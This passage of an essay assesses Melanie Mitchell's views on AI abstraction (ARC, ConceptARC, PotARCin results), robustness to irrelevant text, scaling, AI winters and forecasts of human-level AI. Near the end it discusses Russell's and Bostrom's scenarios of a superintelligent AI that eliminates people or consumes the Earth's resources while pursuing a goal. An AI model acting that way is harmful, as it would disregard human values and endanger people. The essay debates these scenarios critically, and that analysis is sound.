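The best-known test of abstraction in AI is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In a 2024 competition the best program solved about 54 per cent of a hidden set of tasks. Soon afterwards an early version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, solved 88 per cent of a similar set. By September 2026 the original ARC was nearly solved, and its makers had released two successors. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) reports scores of 84 to 89 per cent for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on the original ARC's public training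 tasks, although some developers had used those tasks to train their models.

In 2023 Mitchell, Arseny Moskvichev and Victor Odouard published a simpler version, ConceptARC, with 480 tasks built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". People solved 91 per cent of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 25 per cent. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reported that o3 solved 77 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for people. Both human figures come from the 2023 experiment, but the 91 per cent figure allows up to three attempts at each task, while the 73 per cent figure counts only the first attempt because o3 also had only one.

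Mitchell and her colleagues then asked whether o3's score reflected the general ability that the test is supposed to measure. They had asked each model to state its rule as well as draw the grid. In one task, a person correctly gave the rule as removing the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a different rule, which was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. In another task, which was to pick out the middle colour, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 got the right answer by looking for the second-smallest of the rarest colour numbers.

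About 27 per cent of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7 per cent of people's correct answers. The o3 figure is from a run in which it could use code and scored 76 per cent. The real difference may be smaller, because the researchers could not classify the rules behind another 19 per cent or so of people's correct answers, which were unclear or missing. If all of those rules were unintended or wrong, the human figure would be about 26 per cent, though that is unlikely.

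People also saw pictures, whereas o3 read grids of numbers, and a solver who sees colours as numbers will naturally look for numerical patterns. Beger and colleagues accept that people might do the same if they had to work from text. The models did far worse when given pictures. o3 solved 5.6 per cent of the tasks without code and 29.2 per cent with it. With code, it stated the intended rule for 40 per cent of the tasks, so it often understood what to do but failed to produce the result. Its scores therefore overstated its grasp of the concepts on text and understated it on images.

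One way to catch a shortcut is to test the same rule on many grids. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026) did this with 1,600 new tasks, each with ten test grids. It tested only models that anyone can download, including versions of Qwen, Gemma and GPT-OSS. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93 per cent of the tasks but all ten in only 23 per cent. Solving all ten is a strict standard, since a solver with a 95 per cent chance of getting each grid right would complete only about 60 per cent of the tasks. But Qwen averaged only 63 per cent per grid, and the grids it missed in a task followed the same rule as those it solved.

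The same study contains some of the better evidence that these models form abstractions. The researchers recorded the models' internal activity after three examples and checked which tasks produced similar patterns. In the middle layers of Qwen3.5-27B, tasks that called for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced more similar patterns than tasks that didn't in 73 per cent of comparisons, where chance would give 50. Controlling for how similar the grids looked barely changed this. The patterns followed operations more than concepts like "inside and outside", and nobody has yet shown that the model uses them to find its answers. Still, they would be hard to explain if the model only matched surface features.

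*PotARCin* tests whether a model can use one rule in five ways. The model has to write a program for the rule, tell valid examples from invalid ones, make up a new example, repair a broken one, and work backwards from a result to a possible starting grid. The five models tested, including Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, passed all five parts on 21 to 58 per cent of the public ARC tasks, but on only 1 to 8 per cent of 50 new tasks.

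Some of this drop is to be expected, since a solver that passed each part 90 per cent of the time would pass all five only about 59 per cent of the time if its mistakes were unrelated. The contradictions are stronger evidence of inconsistency. When a model had written a correct program for a rule but got another part wrong, its wrong answer conflicted with its own program in almost four cases out of five. A person who had grasped the rule should seldom do that, but Beger and colleagues did not run a formal study with people, so how often people would pass all five parts is unknown. They also ran the models mostly at low reasoning effort. Their results show that recent models apply rules inconsistently, but not how much worse they are at this than people.

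### Irrelevant text, from 2017 to 2026

At both ends of the period, Mitchell wrote about irrelevant text fooling AI programs. In her 2018 essay she mentioned that a few irrelevant words could fool programs that answered questions about a text. Her source was a 2017 study by Robin Jia and Percy Liang of Stanford University. They took passages from the question-answering dataset SQuAD and added a sentence that resembled the question but didn't affect the answer. The average score of sixteen programs fell from 75 to 36 per cent.

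In her June 2026 essay for The Yale Review, Mitchell gave an example from mathematics. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. The size of the five doesn't affect the total, but a program that uses every number in the calculation may subtract them and answer 185. Researchers at Apple had added details like this to a standard set of school problems, and every model they tested did substantially worse.

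In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Samuel Bowman, a computer scientist at New York University, warned against the kind of inference that would treat these two examples as one weakness lasting nine years. He argued that researchers who want to counter hype often cite the failures of old systems as evidence about current ones. One of his main examples was Jia and Liang's study. Newer programs had cut the errors on its altered passages roughly in half by 2019, yet researchers went on citing it as evidence of what language technology couldn't do. Bowman feared that such claims would damage the field's credibility and leave people unprepared for more powerful systems.

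His warning applies only weakly to the 2018 essay, because the study was then about a year old and programs still made many of the same mistakes. It hardly applies to Mitchell's experiments. In 2020 she tested one of the most capable models available and named it, and her later papers also identify the models tested. Lewis and Mitchell narrowed their claim too. The 2025 version of their study is titled *Evaluating the robustness of analogical reasoning in GPT models*, while the earlier title referred to large language models in general. The warning applies more to the children's study, which came out in April 2026 with results from models that were by then well behind the best. It applies much less to *PotARCin*, which appeared only seven months after Claude Opus 4.6.

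Bowman's objection applies most strongly to the kiwi problem. The Apple study first came out in October 2024, but Mitchell used it in June 2026 to illustrate the faults of "today's AI systems", without naming the models it had tested. The study can't show that the leading models of 2026 still subtract the five small kiwis. A correct answer from one of them wouldn't show much either, because the problem and its solution have been on the web since 2024. A fairer test would give current models and people new problems, both with and without new irrelevant details.

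## Scaling, timelines and the views she has revised

Two forecasts that Mitchell rejected in 2018 have now reached their target dates. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, predicted in 2008 that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2015 that Facebook's goals for the next five to ten years included getting better than human level at "vision, hearing, language, general cognition". Mitchell was certain that neither would come true, mainly because she had seen similar predictions fail during her decades in the field.

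### Human-level AI by the mid-2020s

Whether she was right depends on what human-level AI means. If it means solving hard intellectual problems as well as experts do, AI reached it in time, so Legg was right and Mitchell was wrong. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 had solved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, the latest in a run of AI results on open problems.

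A stricter definition requires AI to do a skilled person's whole job, which includes deciding what to try next. In her June 2026 essay for The Yale Review, Mitchell cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that AI will replace 40 per cent of human jobs by 2030. Even if he is right, people will still be doing most jobs several years after Legg's date. By this definition, Legg's forecast has failed and Mitchell was right.

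She doubts forecasts about jobs because she thinks a job is more than a collection of separate tasks. In the same essay she argued that the person doing it has to see how the tasks relate and adapt when something changes. She cited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outdo them within five years. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists. She also cited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who suggested in January 2026 that models might do everything software engineers do within six to twelve months, a period that ends in about a month.

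Mitchell's own standard is humanlike understanding. She described its core at a scientific meeting in 2024 as "being reliable and doing the right thing in a new situation", according to Science News Explores' *Here's why AI like ChatGPT probably won't reach humanlike understanding*. Current models still apply rules too inconsistently to meet that standard. Zuckerberg's goal is easier to judge because it included vision. In 2025, o3 solved under a third of the ConceptARC puzzles presented as images, far fewer than people did.

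Many researchers would have doubted Legg's date. In surveys from 2016 and 2018, which Mitchell cited in her 2021 paper, the median respondent gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by a date between 2040 and 2060. When Lex Fridman asked Mitchell on his podcast around the end of 2019 how many years it would take, she called the question unfair and answered, "more than 100 years". If AI reaches human level within the next few decades, Legg's date will have been much closer than her estimate.

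### Bigger networks and more data

Mitchell doubted that deeper networks and larger datasets alone would produce understanding. In 2018, she wrote that the field would probably need to take "a step backward" from them and return to the study of intelligence itself.

The advice has aged badly. OpenAI instead built GPT-3, with about 175 billion parameters, and larger models followed. Mitchell now accepts that language models improve dramatically as developers make them bigger and train them on more text, and size accounted for most of the WinoGrande scores that surprised her in 2021. If the whole field had stepped back in 2018, it would have missed these improvements, though nobody can say what it might have found instead.

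A year later, she said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that she was "very surprised" at how far brute-force methods had got, and that she could be wrong about their limits. One limit she had in mind was supervised learning, in which people label every example with the right answer. She agreed with the AI researcher Yann LeCun that machines would probably have to learn without labels, and expected this to be harder than people thought. Her objection to supervised learning was fair for the image-recognition programs of the time. But it didn't apply to the language models that were about to succeed, which do most of their learning without labels because the text already contains the next word.

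The prediction about scale holds up better than the advice because of the word "alone". As Mitchell explained in The Yale Review, a language model needs additional training before it can hold a conversation, follow instructions or reason through a hard mathematical problem. Companies also connect models to tools. Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It* describes a 2023 case that shows what a model could do without a tool and where it needed one. The philosopher Raphaël Millière gave GPT a program to calculate the 83rd Fibonacci number (each number in the series is the sum of the previous two). GPT had no tool for running code, but it worked through the program and got the right answer, which it had failed to do when he asked for the number directly. Nobody had trained it specifically to do this. But the ability broke down on more complex calculations, and OpenAI later gave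 ChatGPT a plug-in that runs code.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, depends even more on the software around its language model. The model proposes solutions as computer programs, and other software scores them and sends the best ones back for further changes. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried it on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short for eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, noted that an expert might have obtained any one of these results.

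Mitchell was right that scaling alone would not be enough, but mostly wrong about what else would be needed. She told Fridman that if she had to bet, people would need to understand their own minds to a significant extent before they could create intelligence. Reasoning models and code plug-ins did not require that understanding. In a 2026 Quanta Magazine podcast interview, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, she acknowledged that programming human psychology into machines had never worked as well as letting neural networks learn from data.

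### Winters, cars and robots

An "AI winter" is a period after a boom when enthusiasm, funding and jobs dry up. There was one in the 1970s and another from the late 1980s. When Mitchell received her PhD in 1990, people advised her not to put "artificial intelligence" on job applications. In 2021 she wrote that the cycle of booms and winters was "likely to continue".

No AI winter has come since, but she gave no date. The present boom began around 2010, so it has lasted about as long as the first one and more than twice as long as the 1980s boom. A collapse in investment would only partly prove her right. The earlier winters came after the technology failed to do what its promoters had promised, but investors could lose money today while the systems kept improving.

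The same paper listed self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as technologies that had proved much harder to develop than people expected. That was true in 2021, but within eighteen months ChatGPT could talk about almost anything, and by 2026 Mitchell was writing that users treat chatbots as companions, therapists and even romantic partners.

Mitchell's remarks on cars have held up well. "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think" opened with failed forecasts, such as one from Business Insider of 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020. She told the Lex Fridman Podcast that driving involves an endless variety of rare events, which people handle with common sense but no set of training examples can cover. She expected companies to redefine "self-driving" to mean driving in carefully mapped areas, where cars wouldn't need full common sense. She thought a car that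 could take its sleeping owner anywhere was a very long way off.

This is largely what happened. By the end of 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in mapped parts of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and other American cities, but nobody sold a car that could drive itself everywhere. She was wrong that these areas would also need their own sensors, because Waymo's cars carry theirs.

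Housekeeping robots have taken longest. When 1X began taking orders for a humanoid home robot in October 2025, the company planned to have staff remotely guide the robot through chores it had not learned.

### GPT-3 and the hard problems

In 2021 Mitchell also objected to calling GPT-3 a step towards general intelligence. Bar-Hillel had coined the term "first-step fallacy" for this mistake. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took up the term, and his brother Stuart compared the fallacy to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. One of Mitchell's examples was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. People hailed it as the first step of a revolution, but its method of searching through huge numbers of moves did not lead to machines that could converse or drive.

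GPT-3 was a step towards more general systems, even if general intelligence in Mitchell's sense turns out to need something else. Its successors kept the basic method and added to it, and a single model can now translate, write programs and do mathematics. Mitchell returned to the chess comparison in her 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, wondering whether AI's success in mathematics would spread to other fields or, like Deep Blue's victory, lead nowhere in particular. But Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude can hold conversations and write programs as well as do mathematics.

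She deserves more credit for a second point in the 2021 paper, that tasks people find hard, such as solving complex mathematical problems, are often easier for machines than tasks people do without thinking. The roboticist Hans Moravec had attributed this pattern to evolution, since perception and movement draw on a billion years of it, while deliberate reasoning is a thin, recent layer on top. People therefore underestimate how much work it takes to cross a busy pavement.

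The mathematical results since then fit the pattern well. Fortune traces them back to mid-2025, when models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in geometry, and by July the Jacobian conjecture had followed, while robots were still struggling with housework.

Conversation does not fit the pattern. Mitchell had listed it, along with walking down a crowded pavement, among the things that are easy for people and hardest for machines, but it was one of the first that machines could do. A different explanation covers both cases. Machines can learn from an enormous amount of written mathematics and conversation, but there is very little data on how to move through a crowd. Computers can also often check the answer in mathematics. If this explanation is right, machines will do best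 where there is plenty of data or a reliable check, whether or not people find the task difficult.

Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that recent AI results in mathematics reminded her of an old program by Douglas Lenat, which generated hundreds of combinations of mathematical ideas and left a person to find the few that weren't junk. She said she did not know how much today's systems still work that way. They have one important advantage over Lenat's program, since a computer can often check whether a proof is correct.

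### Surprise and revision

Mitchell admitted to greater surprise after ChatGPT came out. In February 2023 she published a test of ChatGPT, which had given an excellent answer to a business-school exam question but failed once she changed the story around the problem. GPT-4 came out a month later and did far better on exams. In an interview that March, published as The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 088*, she granted that its scores were amazing but still objected that a good exam result need not mean the same thing for a machine as for a person. She joked that there was no point in saying anything, since it would be disproved the following week. The same year she told Scientific American that she didn't know how language models did what they did, "but they've challenged my views".

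She did not abandon those views. In 2024 she spoke of "a new era of AI", according to Science News Explores, but still thought that humanlike understanding would probably not come from language models. She returned to the question when reasoning models appeared. In December 2024 she responded to o3 in her newsletter, *AI*, with a post titled "Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?", and acknowledged in the subtitle that the model "aces" ARC. She titled a March 2025 post "AI learns to reason (or does it?)", and in October 2025 she asked whether reasoning models abstract and reason like humans. By then she could draw on her own group's tests of o3 on ConceptARC.

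Her view on whether AI needs a body has softened too. In 2019 she told Fridman that she was becoming "an embodiment adherent", someone who thinks a machine without a body will find it very hard to learn what it needs to know about the world. In March 2026 she told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that she was "agnostic" about whether intelligence requires a body, though she thought having one made learning more efficient. Asked whether language models were the best route to human-like intelligence, she said they don't "yet" have the world models and capacity for analogy that people use to deal with novelty, whereas in 2021 she had written that a machine exposed only to language could not gain an understanding of the world at all.

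Mitchell made her broadest admission in the interview that Quanta Magazine published in August 2026. When the host, the mathematician Steven Strogatz, asked what had surprised her most, she said it was how far AI had got just by training on huge amounts of human language and images: "I never would've dreamed it." She does not appear to have revised her views publicly since.

These are admissions of surprise, and she has less often said that a particular claim was wrong. Strogatz reminded her of a remark from their previous conversation, in about 2021, that machines seemed unable to transfer their brilliance beyond the domain they had trained on, and asked if it was still true. She answered that she had been talking about a program for a single Atari game, and that language models train on so much that "in some sense, they don't have to transfer anything". The systems have certainly changed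 in that way, but her answer makes the old claim very hard to test, since outsiders seldom know what a model has trained on. Using unsolved problems as tests avoids part of this difficulty, because a model can't have memorised a solution to the Jacobian conjecture that nobody had found.

The Yale Review essay, published between the two 2026 interviews, is her fullest statement of her current views. She credits AI with gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad, help with long-standing problems in mathematics and biology, and better weather forecasts. Her criticism concerns "jagged intelligence", which means that a system does very well on some problems but fails on others that look similar. She argues that being good at one thing is not a sign of being good at related things in AI systems, as it often is in people. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in late 2025 that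 the models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

But much of the evidence in her essay comes from older systems, including a 2018 skin-cancer program that was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, and the models that subtracted the small kiwis.

### Intelligence without common sense

The 2026 essay is in tension with an argument Mitchell made in 2019 and again in 2021. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligent system that tries to lower carbon dioxide levels and concludes it should get rid of all the people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had imagined one that uses up the Earth's resources making paperclips. Neither story made sense to Mitchell. She told the Lex Fridman Podcast that a machine intelligent enough to solve climate change would also be intelligent enough to know that humans don't want to die. In 2021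 she wrote that human intelligence seems to be a single integrated system, which includes emotions, a sense of self and common sense, and that it was "not at all clear" that anyone could separate these parts.

Five years later she described systems that outdo people at advanced mathematics but sometimes fail at primary-school problems, which sounds very much like high intelligence without common sense.

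She could reply that these systems are highly skilled but not generally intelligent, and that Russell and Bostrom were talking about general intelligence. This would be consistent with what she wrote at the time. The 2021 paper says that machines can master chess and mathematics while lacking everyday abilities, so she never claimed that any machine with an impressive skill must also have common sense.

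The reply does weaken her case against Russell, because a system can do harm without being generally intelligent if it can carry out an ambitious plan but is poor at judging what people want. Fridman read her a comment from Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, who argued that giving AI the right values becomes a problem well before superintelligence. Mitchell had said something similar in 2018, warning that the greatest danger was that people would trust AI systems too much and give them too much autonomy.

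Another risk is that "general intelligence" will come to mean whatever machines can't yet do. Mitchell told Fridman that this has happened throughout the history of AI. Many people thought that playing chess well required human-level intelligence, then changed their minds when a computer did it. Her 2024 standard of being reliable in new situations can avoid this problem, because researchers can test for it without first agreeing on what intelligence is.

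Bostrom, however, argued that any level of intelligence could go with any final goal, and neither reliability nor common sense settles that claim. A machine might know that people don't want to die and still not act on that knowledge. Language models support Mitchell on whether machines would have such knowledge, since they learn a great deal about what people want from their training text. Her position is harder to defend on whether machines would act on it. In The Yale Review she listed caring about the consequences of one's actions among the things that people have and language models lack. If she is right, a system that doesn't care about the consequences of its actions has solved the Jacobian conjecture, and great ability in at least one field does not bring human values with it.
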